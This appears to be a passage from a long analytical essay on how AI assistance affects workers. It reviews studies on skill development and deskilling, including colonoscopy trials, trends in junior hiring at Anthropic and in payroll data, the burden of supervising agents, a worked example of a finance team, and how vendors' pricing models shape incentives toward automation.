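Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, varied the penalty for asking an AI for help with puzzles. The 124 participants, all American adults with degrees, put six objects in order by following five logical rules. They worked without AI, then for 20 minutes with or without access to it, then without it again. Participants earned one point for each solved puzzle and lost either 0.1 or 0.18 points for each request, which revealed the correct place of one object.

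People made an average of 6.67 requests at the low price and 3.33 at the high one. The evidence for this difference is weak, since it passed only a lenient statistical test, and 33 of the 82 people with access made no requests.

All three groups got faster with practice. Between the first and last phases, people without AI improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, those with expensive help by 1.66 and those with cheap help by 1.32. The difference between cheap help and no AI was significant only under the same lenient test. At the end, the groups were about equally accurate, but the group with cheap help took longer.

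Wu and colleagues found that the share of time people spent working before they asked for help weakly predicted how much they improved, but the number of requests did not. This supports the idea that thinking about a problem first matters, though the researchers didn't assign anyone to do so.

### Students and workers

The largest body of data is about students. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, used ten years of records from ALEKS, a math platform owned by McGraw Hill, where several of the researchers work. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems that require moving things on the screen. In the nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27 percent relative to graph problems. On supervised placement tests, the odds of answering a word problem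 correctly fell by 25 percent relative to graph problems.

A 25 percent fall in the odds is smaller than it sounds, since it would take a student from 70 percent correct to about 64 percent. The estimate is also imprecise, and Rismanchian and colleagues couldn't see who had used AI. But the time students spent showed no such fall on supervised tests, where they couldn't easily use AI, so AI is the most likely explanation.

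Most of this evidence is about people doing schoolwork. The participants in the fraction and puzzle experiments were adults, but the tasks weren't part of their jobs. Only the developers in Shen and Tamkin's study were learning something their profession uses, and they weren't at work either.

### Doctors who already had the skill

The best-known evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI software can improve detection while it is on by marking suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomized trial of 685 patients in which doctors found an adenoma in 54.8 percent of patients examined with the software and 40.4 percent of those examined without it.

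*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors who regularly used AI performed without it. At four Polish centers, 19 doctors did some colonoscopies without AI both before and after the centers introduced it. In those colonoscopies, they found adenomas in 28.4 percent of patients before the introduction and 22.4 percent after. If the patients were comparable, the doctors were missing adenomas in about six more patients out of every hundred. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

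The study had no comparison group of doctors who never got the software, so anything else that changed at the same time could explain the fall. In Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived. Busier doctors may have been less thorough.

According to The Hospitalist, the researchers were surprised that detection fell most at the centers where it had been highest. That could happen by chance, since a center that has an unusually good period will usually look worse in the next one. Sánchez calls the result a signal that needs further testing, which is about right, especially since the researchers report the fall at several centers and among most of the doctors.

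Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. These are the shares of patients in whom they found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
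|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise to 39.5 percent was statistically significant. Pedersen and colleagues found no sign that either group had gained or lost skill after the AI was removed.

They think timing may explain the difference from Poland. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any harm might fade once people work without the tool again. In another experiment, cited by Pedersen and colleagues, people's eyes moved around the screen less when the software was running, which suggests why there could be harm.

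There are other possible reasons. AI didn't help the experienced Norwegians, so they may never have come to rely on it. The Norwegian study also left out polyps under 5 millimeters, where some of the software's benefit lies, and it was too small to rule out a serious loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one.

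The less experienced doctors also had more than a year of extra practice between the first and last phases. No comparison group practiced without AI, so nobody can tell whether these doctors would have improved more without it.

Some evidence suggests that AI can help doctors acquire this skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that trainees who learned with the software later did better colonoscopies than conventionally trained doctors. But the study was retrospective and included only six doctors. If the effect is real, it may be because the software shows trainees where to look but leaves the examination to them, whereas a coding assistant can do the whole task.

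### What users say about their own learning

A survey that Anthropic launched in April 2026 seems to contradict most of these experiments. Of about 9,700 Claude users, 68 percent said they learn more with AI, and 57 percent said it has made their skills more valuable. Anthropic linked the answers to usage records. People who delegated heavily to Claude were about as likely as everyone else to say they learn more, and more likely to say their skills had become more valuable.

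The survey can't show whether people are losing skills or failing to acquire them, because users don't know how much they would have learned without AI. The trainee controller who went from 30 to 45 with AI would truthfully say they had learned something, but wouldn't know they could have reached 60 without it.

"Learning more" can also mean learning a little about many things. Suppose a developer with AI has time to try two new libraries and learns 50 percent of what matters about each, while a developer without AI tries one and learns 67 percent. The first has learned more in total, but may be worse at finding a bug in either library than the second is in the one they tried.

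People can sometimes tell when they have learned less. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the AI group rated its own learning lower, and some participants said they had been "lazy". But they were judging one hour of work right after doing it, which is easier than judging a year of work. People can also misjudge how AI affects them. METR found that experienced developers working on code they knew well overestimated how much AI had sped them up.

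Anthropic surveyed regular Claude users, so it would have missed anyone who stopped using Claude because they felt their skills were getting worse. The company says the answers don't rule out that people's skills eroded. A skill's market value can rise even as the people who have it get worse at it.

### Supervision and the skills worth keeping

People need their skills to check the AI's work, which is the strongest practical reason to worry about losing them. When Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers, more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20 percent of their work. They supervised or checked the rest. Anthropic calls this a "paradox of supervision" because using Claude well takes coding skills that may fade if people use Claude too much.

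Some of the 53 employees Anthropic interviewed described how this could happen. An engineer who debugs a hard problem by hand reads a lot of irrelevant code but learns how the system works. Claude goes straight to the problem, so the engineer doesn't learn this. A security engineer said Claude had proposed a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way" and that only someone with experience would have noticed the danger.

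In the earlier freight example, the controller fixed 35 percent of the AI's mistakes and improved on any AI that was right less than 70 percent of the time. If lack of practice cut that 35 percent to 25 and nothing else changed, the controller would improve only on an AI that was right less than 62.5 percent of the time. People who understand their task also get more verified successes from Claude Code, so losing that understanding could make them worse at directing an agent as well as checking it.

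Some of Anthropic's engineers reply that they no longer need the skills they are losing. One was certain of getting worse but said the skills "could come back if they ever needed to". Another objected that the idea of getting rusty assumes coding will return to the way it was. Most programmers have already given up one skill, managing a computer's memory by hand, because programming languages do it for them.

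This reply is convincing for skills that people don't need to judge the result. Shen and Tamkin made a similar judgment when they left syntax out of their quiz. The reply becomes more convincing as software takes over the checking, as it has for dangerous commands in Claude Code. It is weaker for skills people need to decide what the work should achieve or to learn something harder. Liu and colleagues point out that a student who never understood fractions will struggle with algebra, even though a calculator can do fractions.

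The claim that lost skills would come back is untested for programmers. The Norwegian results fit it, but don't show that anyone lost a skill and then recovered it. The claim also applies only to people who once had the skill. One senior engineer at Anthropic said that someone earlier in their career would need "a lot of deliberate effort" to keep improving. Another said that junior colleagues ask fewer questions now, though they get better answers and learn faster. If firms also hire fewer juniors, fewer people will learn these skills.

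The respondents work for the company that makes the tool. They didn't answer anonymously, and those with strong views about Claude may have been more likely to respond. They also disagree, and the survey can't show who is right.

### Design choices

"Tested" in this table means that researchers assigned the design at random and measured its effect on learning or behavior.

| Design choice | Evidence | Status |
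|---|---|---|
| Give hints first | No detectable exam loss with the hint tutor, against a 17 percent loss with the open one | Tested on students |
| Let people try, then give feedback | In a trial of 968 people that Fan describes, AI feedback on practice conversations greatly improved their empathic communication | Tested for one skill |
| Ask only questions that prompt reflection | In a semester-long trial with 329 students, also in Fan's review, students were much less likely to revise their work than when the AI gave direct advice | Tested on students, with poor results |
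| Charge for each request | People probably ask less, and may learn slightly more | Tested on puzzles, with weak results |
| Explain on request | Developers who asked for explanations scored higher, but they chose to ask | Untested |
| Require a first attempt, or delay the help | Wu and colleagues suggest both | Untested |
| Schedule practice without AI | Some Anthropic engineers do this to stay sharp | Untested |
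| Offer a learning mode | Anthropic and OpenAI sell products that have one | Untested |

Learning modes, such as ChatGPT's Study Mode and Claude Code's Learning and Explanatory modes, are meant to help users understand the work as well as finish it. To evaluate one, a company would have to turn it on by default for a random half of new users and later test both halves without AI. Comparing users who switch it on themselves with those who don't wouldn't isolate its effect, because the first group probably cares more about learning.

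Liu and colleagues doubt that such features will do much, calling them "band-aids" because AI makes it so tempting to hand over the work. Bastani and colleagues studied students in a classroom, who used a tutor that the researchers had assigned. A worker with a deadline can switch off the learning mode or open another chatbot, so hints are likely to work only if the employer allows time for them.

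Giving hints for everything would also be wasteful. In the monthly report, the AI could match payments to bank statements itself and hold back only its explanation of the freight costs until the controller has written one. A trainee could write their own explanation first for most of the large differences, and a veteran for a few.

The same routine could measure whether skills last. Suppose there are 40 large differences a month, and the product picks four at random for the controller to explain before seeing the AI's answer. At 20 minutes each, this takes 80 minutes a month. One controller produces only 48 answers a year, enough to estimate a 70 percent success rate to within about 13 points. Twenty controllers produce 960, enough to estimate the group's rate to within about 3 points if their answers are independent. To find out whether the practice helps, the company would need to randomly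 assign some controllers to skip it and give both groups the same unassisted test at the start and end of the year.

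## Checking hiring, workload and control after deployment

A product that assists people can start to replace them without anyone redesigning it. The vendor installs a better model, users hand over more of their work, and the employer stops filling positions when people leave. Tests before release can't detect these changes, so somebody has to measure again after the product has been in use for a while.

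Counting layoffs can miss replacement or detect it late, because a company that needs fewer people can wait for some to leave. Hires that the company would otherwise have made also go unrecorded.

### What Anthropic's customers reported

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (November 2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude, from new startups to century-old firms. Interviewees explained who or what had gained from many of their uses of AI. According to *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), 55 percent of those uses raised the company's output and 19 percent cut its costs. Only 7 percent benefited employees directly, nearly all by removing tedious work, and 1 percent gave people more time off.

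Two thirds of the companies, or about 39, said AI had led them to hire less. Only two had automated jobs and laid off the people who held them. (Five others dismissed employees who refused to use AI.) Counting only layoffs would have missed the drop in hiring at nearly all of these companies. Some didn't replace people who left, while a larger number found they could grow without adding staff. Output can rise while hiring falls if demand doesn't grow fast enough, as in the earlier elasticity calculation.

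Management at one company wanted its document-approval tool to double each reviewer's output and cut the next year's hiring needs by more than 90 percent, though the tool looked like an assistant because human reviewers still completed the reviews. The reviewers didn't want twice the workload. Some finished a review in two minutes while others took more than ten, and managers considered offering gift cards to speed them up. A two-minute review is an improvement only if it catches as many errors as a ten-minute one, which a count of finished reviews doesn't measure.

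Contractors often lost work before employees did. Nine companies cut back on outsourced software development, customer service or legal work, and one financial firm dropped more than 100 offshore contractors. A check that covers only a company's own staff would leave these people out.

Some workers also lost control over how they spend their day. At one company, a supervisor starts the morning with an AI-generated report on each employee's workload and errors, and can ask employees why they slowed down during a particular hour.

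Workers have good reason to hide the time AI saves them. One executive complained that employees wouldn't say how much time they saved because they wanted to spend the ten hours a week walking their dogs. A legal assistant whose AI-drafted letters had impressed two partners refused to share the method. If a company asks people how many hours AI saves and then gives them more work, it is unlikely to get accurate answers the next time.

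*AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) explains that Anthropic chose the companies for their range, so the two-thirds figure is not an estimate for the whole economy. All of the companies are customers, so the sample leaves out firms that tried Claude and gave up on it. Managers may also credit AI for a hiring slowdown that has other causes.

Anthropic has an interest in reporting higher output and few layoffs. The finding on hiring is less flattering, which makes it a little more believable, though it might appeal to buyers who want to save on salaries.

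### Anthropic's study of its own staff

A month earlier, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) had examined their own employer in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. They could use records that outsiders rarely see, including AI usage logs, calendars and job interview scorecards.

By August 2026, the agents that Anthropic employees ran interactively were working six hours for every hour staff worked. Park (2026), in *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, a Korean summary of the study, explains how the researchers counted these hours. They assumed a 40-hour week for each employee and added up the time of every agent, including helpers started by other agents. An agent that splits a job among ten helpers for an hour therefore adds at least ten hours. The researchers left out waits of more than 30 minutes, which suggests that they counted shorter waits as work.

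So six agent hours don't replace six hours of human work. Some of what agents do is also work that nobody would have done otherwise. In an August 2025 survey, Anthropic's engineers and researchers estimated that this was true of 27 percent of the work they did with Claude.

*‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that since early 2025 the junior share of new technical hires has fallen from 27 to 9 percent, and the junior share of all technical staff from 21 to 14 percent. The junior share hardly changed in nontechnical departments.

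The number of junior technical employees can still rise when their share falls, and Anthropic tripled in size within a year. 凤凰网's *Anthropic报告：AI重塑公司用工结构，初级技术岗招聘明显收缩* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that technical staff went from 61 to 56 percent of the workforce. If the company grew from 1,000 to 3,000 people over the same period, its junior technical staff would have grown from about 128 to 235. Had juniors kept their old share of technical jobs, there would have been about 353 of them, or 118 more.

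AI probably explains part of the fall in the share of juniors. In an April 2026 survey, about a third of the company's machine-learning managers and a fifth of its software-engineering managers said they had hired less because of AI. A richer and better-known company can also attract more experienced people, which would lower the share of juniors even without AI.

### When attention runs short

The employees who remain do more work managing agents. In the same April survey, 20 percent said that their work had changed from doing tasks to managing several Claudes. The share of interactive sessions spent on "meta-work", such as writing instructions for agents or building dashboards to monitor them, rose from 10 to 22 percent in a year. The 22 percent is a share of sessions that a model estimated from 2,000 one-line summaries, though Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt*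 (2026) describes it as a share of employees' time. The figure also leaves out the time people spend checking ordinary work, so it's a poor measure of supervision.

Wilmers and colleagues call human attention the bottleneck. In Claude sessions, agents spent about 80 percent of the time waiting for a person. Even nontechnical employees would need half their working week, or 20 hours, to read everything their agents write. At the study's assumed reading speed of 250 words a minute, that is 300,000 words a week, so presumably almost nobody reads all of it.

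*Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An agent that waits through someone's lunch break costs very little. The much bigger problem is that a person who can't keep up with the requests may start approving them unread, which the 80 percent figure doesn't measure.

Engineers submitted about five times as many code changes as in December 2025. To separate AI's effect from the company's growth, the researchers compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who hadn't, and found that the adopters' output grew more. They also compared the code each person produced with and without an agent in the same month, and found no difference in how much was later deleted or reversed.

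The engineers chose when to adopt agents, so they may have started just as they took on bigger projects. Anthropic also hasn't released the raw data, so nobody outside the company can repeat the analysis.

Bot Mutiny summarizes a Guardian article in which several researchers criticized the study. Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, said it was "written from the perspective of a company that wants to sell shares" (Anthropic was preparing to list on the stock market) and that no outside auditor had checked it. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute called it "shortsighted" to shift software work to AI while hiring fewer beginners.

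Posada's objection applies more to Anthropic's explanations for its hiring than to its hiring counts. Anthropic almost certainly knows how many juniors it hired, but it sells agents, so it benefits from saying they were the reason. Its experience also may not apply to ordinary employers, which don't have early access to new models and aren't tripling in size.

### Young workers in the payroll data

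Finding out whether employers in general hire less where AI automates work requires independent data, because a single company's records can't show it. The best-known attempt is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from ADP, a payroll company. The latest version, from August 2026, follows between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month through June.

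They sort occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could in principle speed up or take over. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young workers at the start, that leaves 89 in the exposed occupations, compared with 110 elsewhere:

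shortfall = 1 − 89/110 = 19 percent

On the same measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025. The main estimates in earlier versions of the paper, 13 and 16 percent, came from a different method, so comparing them with the new 19 percent would exaggerate the growth. The gap comes mostly from reduced hiring, as at Anthropic's customers. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and base pay hasn't adjusted in the same way.

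Brynjolfsson and colleagues also group occupations by how people use Claude in them. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use it to automate tasks. Employment has been flat or rising, especially for experienced workers, in occupations where people mostly use it to augment their own work.

This comes closest to evidence that the kind of use affects jobs, but we can learn little from it about any particular product. The main results rely on Anthropic's labels from March 2025, which covered only its chat service and don't measure how much Claude decides. Occupations whose tasks people can hand over entirely may also differ in other ways, such as having clearer rules, and may have been losing entry-level jobs for other reasons.

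The three economists don't claim to have measured what AI caused. They list several weaknesses themselves:

- Exposed occupations were already diverging from others before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic.
- The gap shrinks when they control for education.
- It is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. The main sample includes only firms that ADP observed throughout, and it contains too many large firms and too many AI-exposed jobs.

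Other researchers give more weight to timing. Morgan Frank of Case Western Reserve University told the Guardian that conditions in AI-exposed occupations got worse before ChatGPT came out, and that its launch doesn't seem to have coincided with any major worsening. Frank also suggested that companies may be reversing their pandemic hiring, or blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that by November 2022 the exposed occupations had returned to roughly where they were before the pandemic, so the later decline took them below that level. Both observations could be true. The two sides disagree partly about which period counts as normal and partly about whether to look at young workers separately.

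Higher interest rates are another possible cause, since they discourage companies from expanding. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) argues that rates affect employment overall but don't explain well why entry-level hiring in particular fell so much. The newer data support this argument, because the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked.

Peter McCrory, who leads Anthropic's economic research and worked on both of its workplace studies, wrote in July that "we don't see significant impact" of AI on the American labor market. Unemployment stood at 4.2 percent in June (Fortune, 2026). The payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues conflicts with this less than it seems to, because it also finds no widespread job losses. Total employment in its sample grew about 6 percent, and employment in the most exposed occupations grew 4 percent. A large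 drop in hiring among 22- to 25-year-olds can coexist with low unemployment.

Employers have reason to look at junior hiring separately, because a company's total headcount could look healthy for years after it stopped training beginners.

### Which tasks people lose

A job can also get worse while the number of jobs stays the same. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Swayamdipta and Zhou (2026) surveyed workers and developers about 171 tasks, then used language models to extend the ratings to 10,131 tasks that people do on computers. Tasks that workers associate with happiness or with feeling in charge of what they do may be disproportionately exposed to AI.

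It's plausible that AI is taking over tasks workers enjoy, because a lot of writing, planning and design is both enjoyable and within reach of a language model. The evidence is tentative, though, because exposure means that AI could do a task, not that an employer has handed it over, and language models supplied most of the ratings.

Developers said they emphasized politeness, strictness and imagination in AI systems, while workers preferred straightforward, tolerant and practical ones.

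People who can choose what to delegate often keep the parts they like. Anthropic's engineers said in 2025 that 44 percent of their work with Claude consisted of tasks they wouldn't have enjoyed. One said that the more excited they were about a task, the less likely they were to use Claude. The engineers also mostly kept high-level design for themselves, although many called the boundary between what they delegated and what they kept a "moving target". Employees have less say over what they delegate when their company requires them to use the tool.

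A construction project manager at one of Anthropic's customers used to phone every building site each morning to write a daily report for clients. An agent now does this, and the manager talks with clients about more important problems. Elsewhere, heavy users of AI sent colleagues long texts, nicknamed "Claude grenades", that took seconds to generate and much longer to understand. A company that measures only the sender's time would record a gain and miss the time colleagues spent reading.

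A yearly check could include asking workers which tasks they would least like to lose, and then finding out who does those tasks now. It should also cover the work that one person's AI use creates for others.

### A year in a 40-person team

Suppose a manufacturer has a finance team of 30 experienced people and ten trainees. In January, it introduces an AI that drafts explanations of unusual costs for the monthly reports. A year later, the company repeats its measurements. The numbers are invented, but the starting share of planning decisions matches the 70 percent that Anthropic found in Claude Code.

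| Measure | At the start | A year later | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning decisions made by people | 70% | 48% | People have lost many decisions, mostly small ones |
| Drafts that people reject at review | 18% | 6% | The AI has improved, but people also check less well |
| Unassisted test, trainees | 45 | 49 | They are learning much too slowly |
| Unassisted test, experienced staff | 72 | 70 | No clear change |
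| Junior hires per year | 6 | 2 | AI has probably begun to replace new staff |
| Hours spent supervising AI, per person per week | 4 | 11 | Supervision has taken the place of other work |

The company samples 200 planning decisions at the start and another 200 a year later. A decision counts as a person's only if they made it before seeing the AI's suggestion, or changed the suggestion. The share of decisions made by people fell by 22 points, which is too much to be chance. But 40 decisions in each sample involved large sums, and people made 36 of those at the start and 34 a year later. Because people still make nearly all the decisions that involve a lot of money, this result alone would be no reason to change the product.

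**Rejections.** A low rejection rate is as ambiguous as the high approval rates for Claude Code. To interpret it, an expert from another team rechecks 200 drafts from each period without knowing what the reviewers decided:

| | At the start | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 40 | 20 |
| Wrong drafts that reviewers caught | 30 | 8 |
| Correct drafts that reviewers rejected | 6 | 4 |
| Wrong drafts that got through | 10 | 12 |

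The AI makes half as many mistakes as before, but the finished reports are no more accurate, because reviewers now catch 40 percent of the wrong drafts instead of 75 percent. If they still caught 75 percent, they would reject about 11 percent of all drafts rather than 6 percent, so the improvement in the AI explains only part of the fall in the rejection rate.

For each test, everyone explains 40 old charges without AI, and only people who took both tests count. A sister team that doesn't have the product yet takes the same tests. Trainees with the product went from 45 to 49, while the sister team's trainees went from 44 to 61, so the effect on trainees is −13 points. The sister team's experienced staff went from 71 to 72, and the effect on experienced staff is −3, which could easily be chance. As in several of the skill experiments, the main concern is people who are still learning.

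**Junior hires.** Six experienced people left during the year, as in the year before. The company had previously replaced all the leavers with juniors, but this time it hired only two, which left the team at 36. The sister team also lost six people but hired five, so a general hiring slowdown probably explains little of the difference. Because the numbers are so small, the company should also ask the manager why each of the four positions stayed empty. If three are empty because the AI covers the work, that is replacement, even though nobody lost their job. The company should count contractors in the same way.

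The team now spends 396 hours a week on supervision, up from 160. This includes writing instructions, reading drafts and fixing them. But the AI writes four times as many drafts as before, so each one gets about 40 percent less time, which may be why reviewers miss so much. Reviewing fewer drafts, but more thoroughly, would probably help, starting with the ones that involve the most money.

According to the same time records, the time each person spent explaining costs by hand fell from 18 to 7 hours a week. This work and supervision together took 880 hours a week at the start (40 people at 22 hours) and 648 a year later (36 people at 18 hours). Of the 232 hours saved each week, 160 correspond to the four empty positions and 72 went into other work.

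The company should report all of this for the team as a whole. If managers use the records to question individuals, as the supervisor with the morning report does, people will log whatever looks best.

The company may be happy to save four salaries, but its trainees are improving too slowly. At 4 points a year, they would need almost six more years to reach the 72 points that the experienced staff scored at the start, compared with less than a year and a half at the sister team's pace. Only 24 experienced staff are left, and if six keep leaving every year, they will all be gone in four years.

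## Whether AI companies gain more from full automation

A manufacturer that uses AI instead of filling four finance positions saves four salaries. Whether the AI company also gains depends on how it charges.

### Three ways to charge

Under per-seat pricing, the customer pays a fixed monthly fee for each person who uses the product. Microsoft launched its office assistant, 365 Copilot, at $30 per user per month in 2023. Under per-token pricing, the customer pays for the amount of text the model reads and writes. Anthropic and OpenAI charge this way when companies build on their models. A vendor can also charge per completed task. Intercom, which sells customer service software, introduced a fee of 99 cents for each conversation its AI agent resolved.

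Suppose a distributor has 50 clerks who process 20,000 supplier invoices a month. An AI drafts all the entries and completes 5,000 of the simplest invoices without a clerk. The vendor could charge $100 per seat each month, $5 per million tokens, or $1 for each invoice the AI completes alone. At 50,000 tokens per invoice, each scheme brings in $5,000 a month. Computing costs $2 per million tokens, so the vendor makes a monthly profit of $3,000 under all three.

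Once a better model becomes available, the distributor can let it complete 15,000 invoices alone, at 120,000 tokens each, and keep 20 clerks for the rest. Or it can keep all 50 clerks, give them more AI help with each invoice, and take over a sister company's invoices.

| Per month | At the start | Fewer clerks | More output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| Invoices processed | 20,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
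| Invoices the AI completes alone | 5,000 | 15,000 | 7,500 |
| Tokens used | 1 billion | 2.05 billion | 2.1 billion |
| Vendor's profit, per seat | $3,000 | −$2,100 | $800 |
| Vendor's profit, per token | $3,000 | $6,150 | $6,300 |
| Vendor's profit, per completed task | $3,000 | $10,900 | $3,300 |

Losing the 30 clerks as users costs the vendor money only if it charges per seat. A vendor that charges per token has little reason to care who does the work, as long as there is more of it. A vendor that charges per completed task earns over three times as much when the clerks leave as when they stay.

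Per-seat pricing protects the clerks less than this suggests, because the vendor can change its prices. If a clerk costs $5,000 a month, the distributor saves $150,000 a month by employing 30 fewer clerks. The vendor could restore its original profit by raising the fee from $100 to $355 per seat, which would add only $5,100 to the distributor's bill. The vendor could also charge for agents as if they were users. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, suggested in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the company's per-user business would extend to agents.

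Charging per task is hard because someone has to define "completed". Intercom, for example, has counted a conversation as resolved if the customer left without asking for more help, which includes customers who gave up.

Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public shows how much its revenue depends on what people use Claude for. *Is Anthropic Worth $2 Trillion?* (Armstrong, 2026) reports that business users who don't use Claude Code spend less than $75 a month, while the top 5 percent of users, who do use it, spend about $1,500. People delegate more in Claude Code than in chat, but they also do different work there, so the gap doesn't measure how much revenue delegation itself brings in.

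The filing also describes Anthropic's constant need for customers to run more tasks. Each new model cuts the cost of a task by 25 to 45 percent, and the cut for one recent release was 40 percent (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). After a 40 percent cut, a customer has to run 67 percent more tasks for Anthropic's revenue to stay the same. So far customers have increased their use by far more than that, since those who were paying a year earlier now pay about nine times as much. The extra tasks can come from new users, existing users who do more, or agents that run unattended, and the filing's figures don't show that Anthropic gains more from any one of these sources.

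### Delegation and token use

The June 2026 Economic Index seems to link Anthropic's revenue more directly to autonomy. Across kinds of output in chat and Cowork, Anthropic found a correlation of 0.68 between the average autonomy rating and the median number of tokens. Squaring that gives 0.46, so differences in autonomy could statistically account for a little under half of the differences in token use between kinds of output.

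The correlation between token use and the number of decisions left to the AI doesn't show that Anthropic wants people to hand over more decisions, even though it sells tokens. An app has many parts, so building one takes a lot of text and involves many choices. Conversations about building apps use more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, and they would probably use a lot even if the user made every decision. Translating a 300-page manual also takes many tokens but leaves the AI almost nothing to decide.

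To find out whether delegation itself increases token use, Anthropic would have to randomly assign users to versions of a product that check in more or less often, then compare the bills for the same work. Even a clear result would not establish a motive, which would take internal documents or a design that the company kept because it raised usage, even though users did worse with it. The August 2026 change of default in Claude Code is consistent with a commercial motive, but also with Anthropic's test results on catching dangerous commands.

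More tokens don't always mean more profit, either. On a flat monthly subscription, each extra token is a cost to the vendor.

The same data suggest why a company that sells tokens might want people involved. Work conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations use 2.07 times as many tokens as those about tasks from the worst-paid third, and users' extra turns account for more of the difference than Claude's longer answers. But the pattern has large exceptions. Pharmacists earn almost three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks use about a twentieth as many tokens.

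### The case that companies favor automation

Acemoglu and colleagues argue that both buyers and sellers of AI have incentives to favor automation. Buyers can use it to reduce the share of profits that hard-to-replace workers claim. Suppose a firm produces $100 of value, of which workers get $40 and shareholders $60. If automating a key task reduces output to $95 but workers' share to $25, shareholders get $70, even though the firm has become less productive. The three economists cite research by Acemoglu and Restrepo, which found that firms do aim automation at tasks where workers earn more than they could elsewhere. They add that managers in conflict with a union have another reason to reduce their dependence on its members.

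Developers sell what buyers want, and they get better at selling it. A company with years of experience in automation software has the staff, customers and sales pitch to sell more of it, and a tool that makes workers indispensable might take business from its main product. Startups often build on big companies' platforms or hope to be bought by one, so they tend to follow those companies' lead. Developers who expect AI to outperform people at everything within a few years also see little point in spending those years on tools to help electricians.

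This account is plausible, but parts of it are weakly supported. Acemoglu and colleagues call their view that firms are neglecting pro-worker tools an "informal assessment". They also concede that if such tools are profitable and merely scarce, the market should eventually supply them. Workers can also be an obstacle when a tool requires them to learn new skills or change their habits.

Acemoglu puts more weight on the industry's goals. MIT Sloan's *Pro-worker AI doesn’t just happen. Companies need to act* quotes him calling artificial general intelligence (AGI) "the enemy of pro-worker AI". OpenAI's charter defines AGI as outperforming people, so a system that made every accountant twice as good would not qualify. But this is a target for capability, and a developer can still sell a very capable system in a form that leaves people in charge.

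When the startup Mechanize launched in April 2025, its founders said it aimed to fully automate all work. They measured its market by total wages, about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. Mechanize builds simulated workplaces where AI developers can train and test agents, and TechCrunch reported in September 2025 that Mechanize had been working with Anthropic. That shows demand for the training material, but it doesn't mean that customers share the founders' aim.

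Larger companies have also given investors market-size estimates that only make sense if AI earns money from work people now do. In August 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic planned to put its "total addressable market", the yearly revenue it would have if it captured the entire market, above $30 trillion. According to *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more* (Dina, 2026), the estimate counted all the work that AI models could complete. The 191 technology companies in a broad index of American stocks had combined revenue of $2.4 trillion last year, so software budgets could not supply anything close to $30 trillion.

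The investor Alex Brunicki, quoted in *Anthropic's $30 trillion market size estimate* (Nolan, 2026), interprets such a market as "essentially the labor market for that work output". The Journal's report was based on unnamed sources and appeared two months before the filing. SpaceX, which also develops AI, claimed a similar market of $28.5 trillion in its own filing, of which $22.7 trillion was AI applications for businesses (Fortune, 2026).

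Investors discount these figures heavily, and they should. But a company can only reach a small part of the market it describes and still need enormous growth. Anthropic hopes for a valuation of up to $2 trillion. Bernstein and Cummings (2026), in *The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO*, calculate that it would need yearly revenue of $519 billion within five years to justify that. (The assumptions they list actually give about $640 billion.)

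To earn $519 billion at $75 per user per month, Anthropic would need 577 million users, which is more office workers than it could plausibly reach. At $1,500 a month, it would need about 29 million. So the valuation puts pressure on Anthropic to get its typical customer to spend as much as a heavy user of Claude Code. An employer might pay $18,000 a year for an AI that makes an engineer much more productive, or for one that makes a second engineer unnecessary, and Anthropic would earn the same revenue either way.

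### Whether agents outcompete tools

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argued that even a vendor that preferred to sell tools might lose to one that sells agents. Branwen was responding to the idea that AI would be safer if it only gave information and left every action to people.

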